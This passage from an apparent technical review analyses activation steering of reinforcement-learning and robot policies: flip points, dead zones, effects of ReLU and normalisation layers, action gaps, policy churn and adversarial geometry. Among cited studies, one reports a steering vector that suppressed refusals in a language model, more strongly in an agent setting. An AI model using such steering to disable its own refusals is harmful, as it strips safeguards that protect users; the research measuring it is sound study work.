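| LIBERO, 10 tasks | π0.5, flow matching | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| LIBERO, 9 tasks | π0-FAST, tokens | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| MetaWorld, 10 tasks | π0.5, flow matching | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| MetaWorld, 10 tasks | π0-FAST, tokens | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

COAST improved both models, and π0.5 gained more on both benchmarks, though it also had more room to improve on LIBERO. The steering vector helped the token model more on LIBERO and the flow-matching model more on MetaWorld, so its effect did not differ consistently between the two kinds of output.

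Miao and colleagues found zero average gain on MetaWorld when they added the vector to π0-FAST just before its output layer, where the straight-line formula applies. If the model picks tokens by argmax, a coefficient below every flip point leaves the whole run unchanged. They tried coefficients from 0.25 to 1, which may have been too small to flip many tokens. But success rose on some tasks and fell on others, so the steering may still have had an effect. Without the token scores, one cannot tell a dead zone from changes that cancelled out or from chance.

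The two models differ more visibly in which steering strength β worked best. On MetaWorld, with a single matrix, the best β was 0.1 in 23 of 26 tasks for π0.5 but in only 9 of 27 for π0-FAST, which did best at 0.3 or 0.5 in 13 tasks. Dead zones could produce this pattern, because a push too weak to change any token cannot change the outcome. The contrast is weaker on LIBERO, where the best β for π0.5 was 0.1 in six of ten tasks and the best β for π0-FAST ranged from 0.02 to 0.3.

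The best β is also a poor estimate of a flip point, because success may peak at a strength well above the one that first changes an action. On some tasks the best steered result only equalled the unsteered one, so the chosen value means little. On MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues steered π0.5 at layer 11 and π0-FAST at layer 17, and tested a different set of strengths on each. They also tuned a second parameter that controls how strongly each conceptor shrinks the activations, so the same β can have different effects in the two models.

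Results also vary widely among denoising policies, which refine random numbers into movements, as flow-matching models do. In a simulated kitchen, COAST raised the success rate of GR00T N1.5 from 0.59 to 0.75 and that of Diffusion Policy, which is not a VLA, from 0.32 to 0.45. Both gains are closer to π0-FAST's gains than to π0.5's gain on LIBERO. On a real robot arm, COAST raised π0.5's average success over three tasks by about 40 percentage points. But it did little for the gridworld policy of Poupart and colleagues.

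These comparisons show that steering can improve policies with either kind of output. They cannot isolate the effect of the readout, because the models also differ in their layers, training and how they build up a movement. A cleaner test would keep the network, the vector and the states the same and change only the readout. In a token model, an experimenter could record the scores once at each α, then apply argmax and softmax at several temperatures to the same scores.

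## What the layers between the vector and the output add

Experimenters usually add a steering vector well before the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, mostly steered middle layers. The nonlinear layers that follow transform the altered activations before the network scores the actions. Steering at the last hidden layer makes each action's score a straight line in α, but these layers can bend the lines, so that an action loses the highest score and regains it at a larger α. They can also flatten the lines, so that increasing α hardly changes the scores.

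### ReLU units bend the lines

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It passes the result on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so the unit is either on or off. If the vector enters one layer earlier, steering changes the sum of unit j from x_j to

x_j + α(u_j·v),

where u_j is the unit's list of weights. The unit's output is a straight line in α while the unit is on and zero while it is off. Let d_j be the rival's output weight on unit j minus the top action's. The margin slope at a given α is then

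g_b(α) = the sum of d_j (u_j·v) over the units that are on at that α.

The margin's slope stays constant until a unit switches, so the margin is piecewise linear, with a bend at each switch.

Suppose the mouse chooses between right and left, and two ReLU units lie between the vector and the output. The vector raises each unit's input sum by 1 per unit of α. The score of "right" is 2 plus twice the output of unit 2, and the score of "left" is the output of unit 1. In state C, the input sums without steering are −1 for unit 1 and −4 for unit 2.

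| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Output of unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score of right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score of left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Greedy action | right | right | right | tie | left | tie | right |

Unit 1 switches on at α = 1, and "left" overtakes "right" at α = 3. Unit 2 switches on at α = 4. Beyond that point, the score for "right" rises by 2 per unit of α and the score for "left" rises by 1, so "right" leads again above α = 5. If the scores were straight lines in α, each action would lead on at most one interval, but here "right" leads on two.

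Extrapolating from a small push fails in this state. At α = 0.5 neither score has changed, so an experimenter would estimate a slope of zero and predict no flip. Extrapolating from the slope at α = 2 correctly predicts the flip at 3 but misses the return at 5.

In state D the unsteered sums are 5 and 1, so both units are already on. "Left" leads by 5 to 4, and "right" overtakes it at α = 1. At α = 4 the mouse goes left in C, where it goes right without steering, and right in D, where it goes left without steering. With a linear output layer, the same vector could not cause both changes, because a vector that raises "left" relative to "right" in one state does so in every state.

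Larger networks behave the same way, but with many more bends. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) lists components that keep a ReLU network piecewise linear: fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and max or average pooling. With one layer of n ReLU units between the vector and the output, each unit switches at most once during a sweep, so the output has at most n + 1 straight pieces. With several layers, a later unit receives sums that already bend, so it can switch on and off repeatedly.

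### Where the bends stop

Once α is large enough, no more units switch and every score follows a straight line again. With a single ReLU layer, the sign of u_j·v decides whether unit j ends up on, because x_j stays fixed while α(u_j·v) grows in magnitude. The final slopes are therefore the same in every state. In the example, both units end up on and the score for "right" rises twice as fast as the score for "left", so the mouse goes right everywhere.

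The argument extends to deeper ReLU networks. Let f(h; b) be the scores that the remaining layers compute from activations h with constants b. Multiplying both h and b by a positive number multiplies the scores by that number, so

f(h + αv; b) = α f(v + h/α; b/α).

As α grows, h/α and b/α approach zero, and the action scores divided by α approach the scores that the same layers, without their constants, would give v alone. This limit doesn't depend on the state, so unless there is a tie, the same action has the highest score in every state when α is large, as with a linear output layer.

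Negative coefficients can behave differently from the linear case. In the example, a large negative α switches off both units, which leaves scores of 2 and 0, so the mouse goes right at both extremes of α. Such asymmetry may be one reason why subtracting the cheese vector affected the maze network while adding it had little effect.

A policy pushed this far can also give one action a very high probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, scaling up an input in almost any direction eventually brings the probability of one class arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem is about inputs, but the layers after the steered one in a ReLU network are themselves a ReLU network, with the steered activations as input. High confidence under strong steering is therefore poor evidence that the policy has detected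 anything.

### Normalisation makes the effect saturate

A normalisation layer rescales a list of activations to a standard size. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many VLAs, contain many such layers. In a simplified version that scales the list to length 1, the next layer receives

(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖,

where the double bars denote length. Only the direction of the activations survives. As α grows, that direction turns from h towards v, and it can get no closer than v itself.

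Suppose h = (4, 0) and v = (0, 1). Suppose also that the score of "right" is five times the first normalised number and the score of "left" is five times the second.

| α | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of right | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score of left | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Margin of right over left | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2.2 | −4.5 | −4.95 |

The first 4 units of α shift the margin by 5, but the 360 units from 40 to 400 shift it by less than 0.5. With softmax at T = 1, the probability of "left" levels off at about 0.993 instead of approaching 1.

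Here the normalisation divides both scores by the same positive number, so the flip point stays at α = 4. A constant in the output layer changes this. If "right" had a constant of 6, its margin would level off at 1 and the action would never flip, although it would flip without the normalisation. Further layers after the normalisation can have a similar effect.

In another state the activations might be (40, 0). Normalisation turns them into (1, 0) as well, so the unsteered scores are again 5 and 0, but the flip now comes at α = 40. Two states with identical scores can have flip points that differ tenfold. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with such differences by adding α‖h‖v, where v has length 1, and sweeps α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On this relative scale, both states flip at α = 1. The paper explains that activation lengths vary considerably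 with depth and between model families, so a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, a standard transformer's logits converge to the values that the output layer assigns to the normalised v, whatever the prompt. Each block of layers adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum of activations that carries αv forward. Each block's input is normalised, so what it adds stays bounded however large α becomes. At large α, αv therefore dominates the stream, and the final normalisation reduces it to its direction. Consistent with this, the models' average prediction error levelled off at large coefficients in their experiments. With a large enough α, ReLU layers and normalisation both remove the state's influence on the output, but normalisation can leave several options with appreciable probability.

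### Two causes of a flat response

In state C the greedy action stays "right" from α = 0 to 3, for two reasons. Up to α = 1 the scores do not change, because both hidden units are off. Between 1 and 3 the score of "left" rises steadily, but the greedy action does not change until that score passes 2. If only the actions are recorded, these two ranges look like a single dead zone.

Plotting the scores as well as the actions separates the two:

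1. Run a sweep and record every action score at each α.
2. Plot the scores, and the margin of the greedy action over each rival.
3. If a margin shrinks while the action stays the same, the readout is hiding a change.
4. If the scores themselves stay level, the hidden layers are absorbing the push. Comparing each later layer's activations with those of the unsteered run shows where the difference fades.

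The margins alone are not enough, because a push common to all the scores leaves them level.

The experimenter's next step depends on the cause. Replacing argmax with softmax would reveal the change in state C between coefficients 1 and 3, but nothing between 0 and 1. If a margin is shrinking steadily, dividing it by its slope gives a provisional estimate of the coefficient at which the action flips. If the scores are level, there is no slope to extrapolate, and the experimenter has to try larger coefficients or another layer.

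### Plateaus in the residual stream

Experiments on language models have measured flat stretches that arise before the readout. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, which amounts to steering the first prompt with a contrastive vector. They then measured how far the activations after the last layer moved, before they were converted into token scores.

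For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For similar prompts, it was nearly straight. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. The models therefore acquire the flat stretches in training. Argmax cannot cause them, because the measurement is taken before it is applied.

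A jump of this kind also differs from a single bend in a ReLU network. Hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign during an interpolation, but the output usually made only one large jump. The many small changes seem to cancel over most of the range and add up near the boundary.

The width of a plateau depends on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction while keeping their length constant. They recorded the median, over 30 text fragments, of the smallest angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. In their main example, contrastive directions for wealth and gender produced larger responses than random directions. For equal mixtures of two contrastive directions, the activations had to be turned further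 than either direction alone would suggest. The fitted curves imply that the sideways push has to be about 5 per cent larger when the two directions are equally sensitive. This small difference appeared in six models.

These included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings. The two groups perturbed the activations differently, which may explain the disagreement.

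A steering vector can also fade as it passes through the layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked a vector injected into a language model and found that its component in the residual stream decayed exponentially over the later layers. The residual stream would carry the vector forward unchanged on its own, so those layers must have added something that partly cancelled it.

None of these experiments involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they show that trained hidden layers can keep an output nearly constant and then change it abruptly. Argmax therefore may not explain every dead zone in a policy.

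### Dose-response curves in language models

Studies of whole responses give a looser analogy. Each point on their curves averages over many prompts, which hides single flips. Each response is also a long chain of token choices, and a classifier or another model scores the result. These curves cannot separate the effects of the readout from those of the hidden layers, but they can show whether behaviour changes in proportion to the coefficient.

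Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, varied the steering coefficient both in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task with tools. The study covered eight combinations of model and steering goal, across six models, with about 200 test items per combination. If the steering effects in both settings were proportional to the coefficient, the ratio between them would be constant. In all five combinations that allowed the comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11.

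The midpoint of the response curve also depended on the setting. A vector that suppressed refusals in Qwen2.5-7B reached half its effect at a coefficient of 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent setting. For Llama, the midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting, though a stricter analysis left the direction of the change uncertain. In one excluded combination, the effect reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the text had become incoherent. An effect can therefore disappear at high strength because the output breaks down generally, as well as because one option overtakes another.

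In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a similar rise and fall on a larger scale. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Expression of the intended trait typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead. A policy with four moves always produces a valid move, so its closest equivalent to incoherent text is a senseless sequence of moves.

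The sharpest response comes from scaling attention keys, which help determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, rather than from adding a vector. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiplied the keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor. As the factor grew, the shift in the model's internal representations levelled off almost at once, and they compare the factor to an on/off switch. A likely reason is that attention passes its scores through a softmax, which gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring tokens when the scores are large. Increasing the number of steered layers, by contrast, shifted the representations gradually.

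Kang and Kim therefore control the strength through the number of layers they steer. Their method halves that number until the steered model's top token has, in the unsteered model, at least β times the probability of the original top token. With β = 0.5, the best of three values in one comparison, a new token can become the top token only if it originally trailed by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in logits. On IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, the full method raised the share of prompts answered correctly from 73.5 to 78.8 per cent.

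Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, come closest to measuring a threshold. They steered with features, which are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's activations. For each feature, they tested eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 to find the smallest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. In one condition with Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features produced that rise, most of them first at 2, 3 or 5.

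Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between neighbour density and threshold was −0.29 in that condition and reached −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. A regression on such measures explained almost none of the variation in threshold size. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to the coarse grid. Their keyword classifier detected only 57.5 per cent of refusals, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

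This threshold applies to a whole set of prompts, not a single choice, and the correlation is across different vectors on that set. Predicting flip points in a policy requires comparing different states under the same vector.

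## Action gaps: why they are often small and what follows

A flip point is a margin divided by a slope. In an agent that chooses by Q-values, the margin is the difference between two actions' estimated returns, so it depends largely on the task. In many tasks the margin is small in most states, because a single action rarely changes the return by much.

### Why one action matters so little

A Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where the value of a state is its highest Q-value. The Q-values of two actions in the same state can therefore differ only because of the immediate reward or where the action leaves the agent. If the next move can undo a mistake, the difference is small. For the mouse with the cheese n moves away, the best move is worth γ^(n−1) and bumping into a wall is worth γ^n, so the gap is γ^(n−1)(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the gap is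 0.09 at two moves and 0.0135 at twenty. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.01 at two moves.

Short time steps shrink the gap further. Bellemare and colleagues note that an Atari game runs at 60 frames per second and that agents typically choose an action every four frames, so each choice covers a fifteenth of a second. Suppose we split each of the mouse's moves into ten shorter ones and adjust γ to keep the discount over a full move at 0.9. Wasting one short move at the junction then lowers the return by about 0.009, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure, while the value of the junction stays at about 0.82.

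Some actions are also redundant. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists common cases: move actions that do nothing while a character is falling, several actions with the same effect, and different routes to the same place, such as up-then-left and left-then-up. In Pong, only up, down and doing nothing matter, yet some agents choose among 18 joystick actions. The correct Q-values of redundant actions are equal, so small errors in the network's estimates determine which one is greedy.

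Action gaps are large where a mistake can't be undone. In Catch, a toy game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, the gap is large when the ball is diagonally next to the paddle, because the agent has only one move left to catch it. While the ball is high up, most moves are equally good.

### The half-gap rule

If every Q-value in a state changes by less than half the action gap G, the greedy action remains the greedy action. Its Q-value started at Q_top, so it is still above Q_top − G/2. Every other action's Q-value started at Q_top − G or lower, so it is still below Q_top − G/2. At the mouse's junction, where the gap is 0.09, the move cannot change if every Q-value changes by less than 0.045.

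The limit cannot be higher, because the two actions tie if the greedy action loses exactly G/2 and the runner-up gains exactly G/2. The proof does not depend on anything specific to Q-values, so it also holds for logits, with the smallest margin in place of the gap.

For a vector added at the last hidden layer, the rule gives a range of coefficients that cannot change the action. Each score changes by α times the action's gain, and a change common to all the scores has no effect. We can therefore subtract the midpoint between the largest and smallest gains from all of them. No score then changes by more than α times half the range of the gains, so the greedy action is safe as long as

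|α| < G / (largest gain − smallest gain).

In the three-action example with gains of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, the gap was 0.5 in state A and 3.5 in state B. The formula guarantees that the action will not change up to α = 1 in A and α = 7 in B, but the action actually changed at 2.5 and 9. The guarantee is conservative because it covers the worst case, in which the runner-up has the largest gain and the greedy action has the smallest. In both states the runner-up was R, whose gain is only 0.2.

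### What the flips cost

Practitioners had noticed that agents often play almost perfectly while their Q-values are still far from correct. Farahmand explains this with the half-gap rule in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Once the error in a state is below half the gap, the agent picks the best action there, and improving the estimate further doesn't change the choice. Where the gap is tiny, the agent may well choose wrongly, but it loses little value by doing so. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the trade-off: with a large gap, the agent is less likely to confuse actions but loses more value when it does.

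To turn this into a bound, Farahmand assumes that small gaps are rare. The share of states with a gap above 0 but no larger than t is at most c t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants of the task and the best policy's visits determine how much each state counts. A larger ζ means fewer very small gaps. Suppose no estimated Q-value is off by more than δ. The argument then has three steps:

1. The greedy action can be wrong only where the gap is at most 2δ.
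2. A single wrong choice in such a state costs at most 2δ.
3. Such states make up a share of at most c(2δ)^ζ, apart from ties, where a wrong choice costs nothing.

Multiplying the cost by the share gives an average loss per choice of at most c(2δ)^(1+ζ). Mistakes accumulate over a run and can lead the agent into states that the best policy seldom visits, so the bound on the total loss has a further factor C:

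loss ≤ C c (2δ)^(1+ζ).

The theorem covers tasks with two actions. Without any assumption about gaps (ζ = 0), halving the error halves the bound, while with ζ = 1 it cuts the bound to a quarter. Farahmand illustrates this on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, where each round of updates shrank the error in the Q-values by about 5 per cent and the loss from acting on them by about 9 per cent.

For a steered agent with accurate Q-values, this means that a weak vector tends to first flip the choices where a mistake loses the least return, if the slopes are similar across states. But the gap measures only the loss from making a mistake once. If a vector changes the mouse's move at the junction from "right" to "up", the mouse bumps into the wall, stays in the same state and bumps into it again. It never reaches the cheese and loses 0.9, ten times the gap of 0.09. The factor of ten is 1/(1 −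 γ), and C is always at least 1/(1 − γ).

Kolomeytsev (2026) sharpens these results in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, which studies agents whose network estimates only the value of a state. These agents score an action by predicting the next state and estimating its value. Prediction errors and drift in the network both distort the scores. Kolomeytsev proves that, for any finite number of actions, if no score is off by more than δ, the choice can change only where the gap is at most 2δ, and the new choice is worse by at most 2δ. Under a condition like Farahmand's, the average loss per choice again grows at most as δ^(1+ζ), and a constructed example shows that this exponent cannot be improved in general.

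With c = 2, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the chosen action can change in at most 20 per cent of states, and the average loss per choice is at most 0.02. The same calculation applies to a vector added to the last hidden layer of a DQN, where δ is α times the largest gain in absolute value. The share of states in which the action changes therefore grows no faster than α^ζ. Using these bounds requires estimating c and ζ for the agent, for example from its Q-values in a sample of states.

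Kolomeytsev also treats ties separately. If the condition on small gaps holds all the way down to zero, it rules out ties, which is unrealistic for a game with redundant actions. One version of the bound therefore adds the share of tied states as a constant. Ties matter for steering because a tie has no dead zone on at least one side, so any coefficient that favours the unchosen action, however small, changes the choice.

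### Training methods that widen the gap

When action gaps are small, small errors in a learning agent's value estimates can change which action it chooses. In Bellemare and colleagues' cake example, the gap between abstaining and eating is ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can produce an agent that always eats. They therefore changed the rule for learning Q-values to widen the gaps.

The usual rule is the Bellman operator, which replaces each Q-value by

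r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of max_b Q(s′, b)),

where s′ is the next state. Applied repeatedly, it leads to the correct Q-values. The maximum expresses the assumption that the agent will play as well as possible from the next step on. For a bad action that leads back to the same state, this assumption is generous. It values the action as a single lapse, while an agent that wrongly prefers the action in that state will take it again.

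Their consistent Bellman operator changes one case. If the next state is the same as the present one, it uses Q(s, a) in place of the maximum, as though the agent repeated its action. Eating cake leaves the agent in the same state half the time, so its value now satisfies

Q(cake) = −ε + (γ/2) Q(cake),

which gives Q(cake) = −ε / (1 − γ/2). Abstaining is still worth 0, so the gap widens from ε to ε / (1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε with γ = 0.9. The effect is larger for the mouse facing a wall, because bumping into it always leads back to the same square. The value of "up" satisfies Q = γQ and must be 0. The gap at the junction rises from 0.09 to 0.9, exactly what the mouse loses if it bumps into the wall for ever.

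Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that the agent had to balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. Each time step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically took at least 50,000 steps. They stored Q-values on a grid with ten points along each of six dimensions. One grid cell covered 36 degrees of the bicycle's angle to the goal, while a single step usually changed that angle by less than 0.2 degrees. With the ordinary operator, early policies made the bicycle circle endlessly. The consistent operator needed fewer rounds of updates to produce policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal. On a coarser grid with eight points per dimension, only the agents with wider action gaps found the goal.

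In a video game the exact same state seldom recurs at the next step, so the authors also tried advantage learning, a method they adapted from earlier work by Baird. It subtracts a fraction λ of each action's current shortfall:

new Q(s, a) = Bellman update − λ [max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The currently greedy action has zero shortfall, so its value doesn't change, but the value of every other action falls. Once the values settle, each action's new shortfall equals its original shortfall plus λ times the new one. Every gap is therefore 1/(1 − λ) times as wide, or ten times as wide when λ = 0.9. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the best action still has the highest value in the long run if the agent can represent the Q-values exactly. A variant, persistent advantage learning, also favours repeating the previous action.

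They trained DQN agents with these rules on 60 Atari games, after tuning λ on five of them. In the first setting, the emulator randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's inputs with the previous one. Over ten runs per game, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the ordinary rule on 37 games and lower on one, while the persistent variant scored higher on 35 and lower on one. The second setting had no random repeats and twice as much training. There, the median improvement across games was 8.4 per cent for advantage learning and 9.1 per cent for the persistent variant. The mean improvements were 27.0 and 32.5 per cent, because scores on a few games rose far more than the rest.

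On a recorded game of Space Invaders, the new agents had wider gaps than DQN. Their value estimates were also lower and more realistic, since DQN tends to overestimate. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that wider gaps cause this correction. The scores alone don't show how much of the benefit comes from wider gaps and how much from more accurate values.

### When a wider gap does not help

Advantage learning lowers the estimated value of every action except the current greedy one, which is often the wrong choice early in training. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022) show in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* that when the greedy action is wrong, the method lowers the value of the best action, and each such update adds an error to the bound on the agent's loss.

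Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chain of eleven states. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes the opposite way. States on the right give a reward of 1, states on the left give −1, and the far-left end gives 3. The best policy always goes left, but an agent that has looked only a few steps ahead prefers the right-hand side. After ten rounds of updates, the greedy action was still "right" in seven of the eleven states. Their remedy, clipped advantage learning, subtracts the gap between an action's value and the highest one only when that gap is small.

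| Update rule | Rounds until the policy is optimal | Mean action gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman operator | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

Widening the gap delayed the correct policy but did not prevent it. The experiment used a perfect model of the chain and an exact table of Q-values, so there were no estimation errors for a wide gap to guard against. It therefore shows a drawback of advantage learning without its main benefit.

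The size of the gap may not matter at all. Agents that approximate their Q-values learn poorly when γ is low, and a common explanation was that a low γ makes the gaps too small. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this on a chain of 50 states. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times as wide but did not significantly improve learning. Adding 100 to all the Q-values left the gaps unchanged but made them much smaller relative to the values, and learning did not get significantly worse.

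Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the problem to the unevenness of the gaps. With γ = 0.5, the mouse's gap halves with every extra step from the cheese, so it is about a million times smaller at 21 steps than at one. A network with errors of similar size in every state will be accurate enough near the cheese and much too inaccurate far from it. They therefore trained agents on the logarithm of the values, because one wasted step lowers the logarithm by about the same amount at any distance. This removed the problem on the chain. They also report strong results for a modified DQN on 55 Atari games with γ = 0.96, but it did less well at much lower values of γ.

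Uneven gaps also affect steering. With γ = 0.9 and correct Q-values, the mouse's action gap is 6.7 times as wide two moves from the cheese as it is twenty moves away. Suppose a steering vector makes "up" gain on the best action at the same rate in both places, and "up" is the first action to overtake it. The mouse's choice then changes at a coefficient 6.7 times smaller in the distant state. Under these assumptions, increasing the coefficient would change the mouse's behaviour far from any reward first.

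Comparing action gaps across agents can mislead, because multiplying all of an agent's Q-values by ten makes every gap and slope ten times as large without changing the flip points. An agent with a gap of 0.04 and a slope of 0.01 flips at α = 4, while one with a gap of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2 flips at α = 2, even though its gap is ten times as large.

Agents trained to have wide gaps may not be harder to steer. If the network widens the gaps by enlarging the differences between the actions' output weights, the slopes grow too, so the effect on steering has to be measured. By the half-gap rule, wide gaps do protect against errors whose size is fixed in units of the score, which is why some certificates of robustness to altered observations rely on them.

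### Policy churn

How many states have a rival close behind the greedy action? Schaul and colleagues provide indirect evidence from agents in training. They measured how much the greedy policy changes after a single learning update, a phenomenon they call policy churn. For two policies π and π′, they define the policy change in a state as

W = ½ Σ_a |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|,

the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. For greedy policies, W is 1 if the action changed and 0 if it did not, so its average over states is the share of states that flipped.

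This is easy to measure in DQN agents because they keep an older copy of their network, called the target network, to stabilise learning. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks when the copy was exactly one update behind, using game situations from the agent's stored experience. They used 15 Atari games, with three runs each. The agents were DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN that reduces overestimated values, and R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

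One update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 recorded steps of play. Even when performance had stopped changing, as in Pong, where play was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states. At a rate of 10 per cent, ten million updates would change the greedy action a million times in the average state. In a survey for the study, more than 50 specialists estimated how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

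Small gaps explain part of this churn. Advantage learning widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn, and among agents trained with the same method, those with wider gaps tended to churn less. Churn also appears to require a deep network. When the authors stopped training the deeper layers and continued with a linear readout, churn fell sharply, whereas holding the data or the learning targets fixed made little difference. They conclude that churn probably arises when noisy updates alter a network that all states and actions share.

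Redundant actions explain less of the switching than one might expect, because most recorded switches were not between actions known to be equivalent. Even when the agent was given three copies of each of the 18 joystick actions, the switches did not concentrate on the copies. But two different actions can be almost equally good in a particular state, which would explain why the agents kept playing well. In Catch, where the correct values could be calculated, late changes occurred mostly in states with an action gap of zero, and critical choices changed less and less often.

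Churn suggests that small changes in a DQN's scores can flip the action in many states at once. A weak steering vector might do the same, and the share of flipped states would then be a poor guide to the harm to performance. But a learning update alters the weights, and its effect on the scores varies from state to state, whereas a steering vector added at the last hidden layer leaves the weights alone and changes the scores by the same amounts in every state, so every flip is towards an action with a larger gain in score. The size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the data, so a churn rate of 10 per cent can't be converted into a steering coefficient. Schaul and colleagues studied mainly value-based agents. They expected less churn in agents that learn action probabilities directly, although one preliminary result hinted at high churn in some of those too.

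Their measure of policy change applies unchanged to steering, with π as the unsteered policy and π′ as the steered one. For greedy agents, it is the share of states in which the action differs at a given α. For agents that sample, it also includes changes in the action probabilities inside the dead zone. In state A at T = 1, a coefficient of 2 changes the probabilities of L, R and U from 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 to 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, so the policy change is 0.15 for the sampling agent and zero for the greedy one.

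## What research on adversarial perturbations says about flipping an action

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, computed to change the network's output. In a policy with discrete actions, the perturbation pushes the network across the boundary between two actions, as a steering vector does when it flips an action. The distance to that boundary depends on the direction of the push, so a push in one direction can change the action when a push of the same size in another direction does not.

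### Distance and angle

Consider a push at the last hidden layer, followed by a linear output layer. The activations at which the greedy action ties with a rival b form a flat boundary, and the direction w_b − w_top is perpendicular to it. Moving one unit in that direction reduces the margin by ‖w_b − w_top‖, and no other direction reduces it faster. The shortest distance to the boundary is therefore

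D_b = m_b / ‖w_b − w_top‖.

*DeepFool* (2015) derives the same result for classifiers that pick the class with the highest linear score. The rival with the smallest D_b has the nearest boundary.

A steering vector v usually points in some other direction. If θ_b is the angle between v and w_b − w_top, the margin slope is

g_b = (w_b − w_top)·v = ‖w_b − w_top‖ ‖v‖ cos θ_b.

The rival draws level at α = m_b / g_b, by which point the activations have moved a distance of α‖v‖. Substituting the slope gives

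distance along v = D_b / cos θ_b.

Suppose the margin is 1 and w_b − w_top is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The shortest distance is then 2.

| Direction of v (length 1) | Cosine | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | never reached |

With several rivals, the action flips at the smallest D_b / cos θ_b among those with a positive cosine, and the rival with that value may not be the nearest. For example, a rival at distance 2 with a cosine of 0.1 ties with the current action after 20 units, while one at distance 6 with a cosine of 0.5 ties after 12.

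Unlike an action gap, D_b stays the same when the output weights and constants all grow by the same factor.

### Random directions are long detours

A random vector often points roughly towards the boundary in two dimensions, but rarely does in many dimensions. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. For a layer of 256 units that is 1/16, so a random vector has to be about 16 times as long as the shortest vector that reaches the boundary.

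Individual vectors vary widely around this figure. If α can be positive or negative, half of all random directions in 256 dimensions need more than about 24 times the shortest distance to reach the boundary with a given rival action, while one in twenty needs less than about 8 times. If α must be positive, half of all random directions never reach that boundary.

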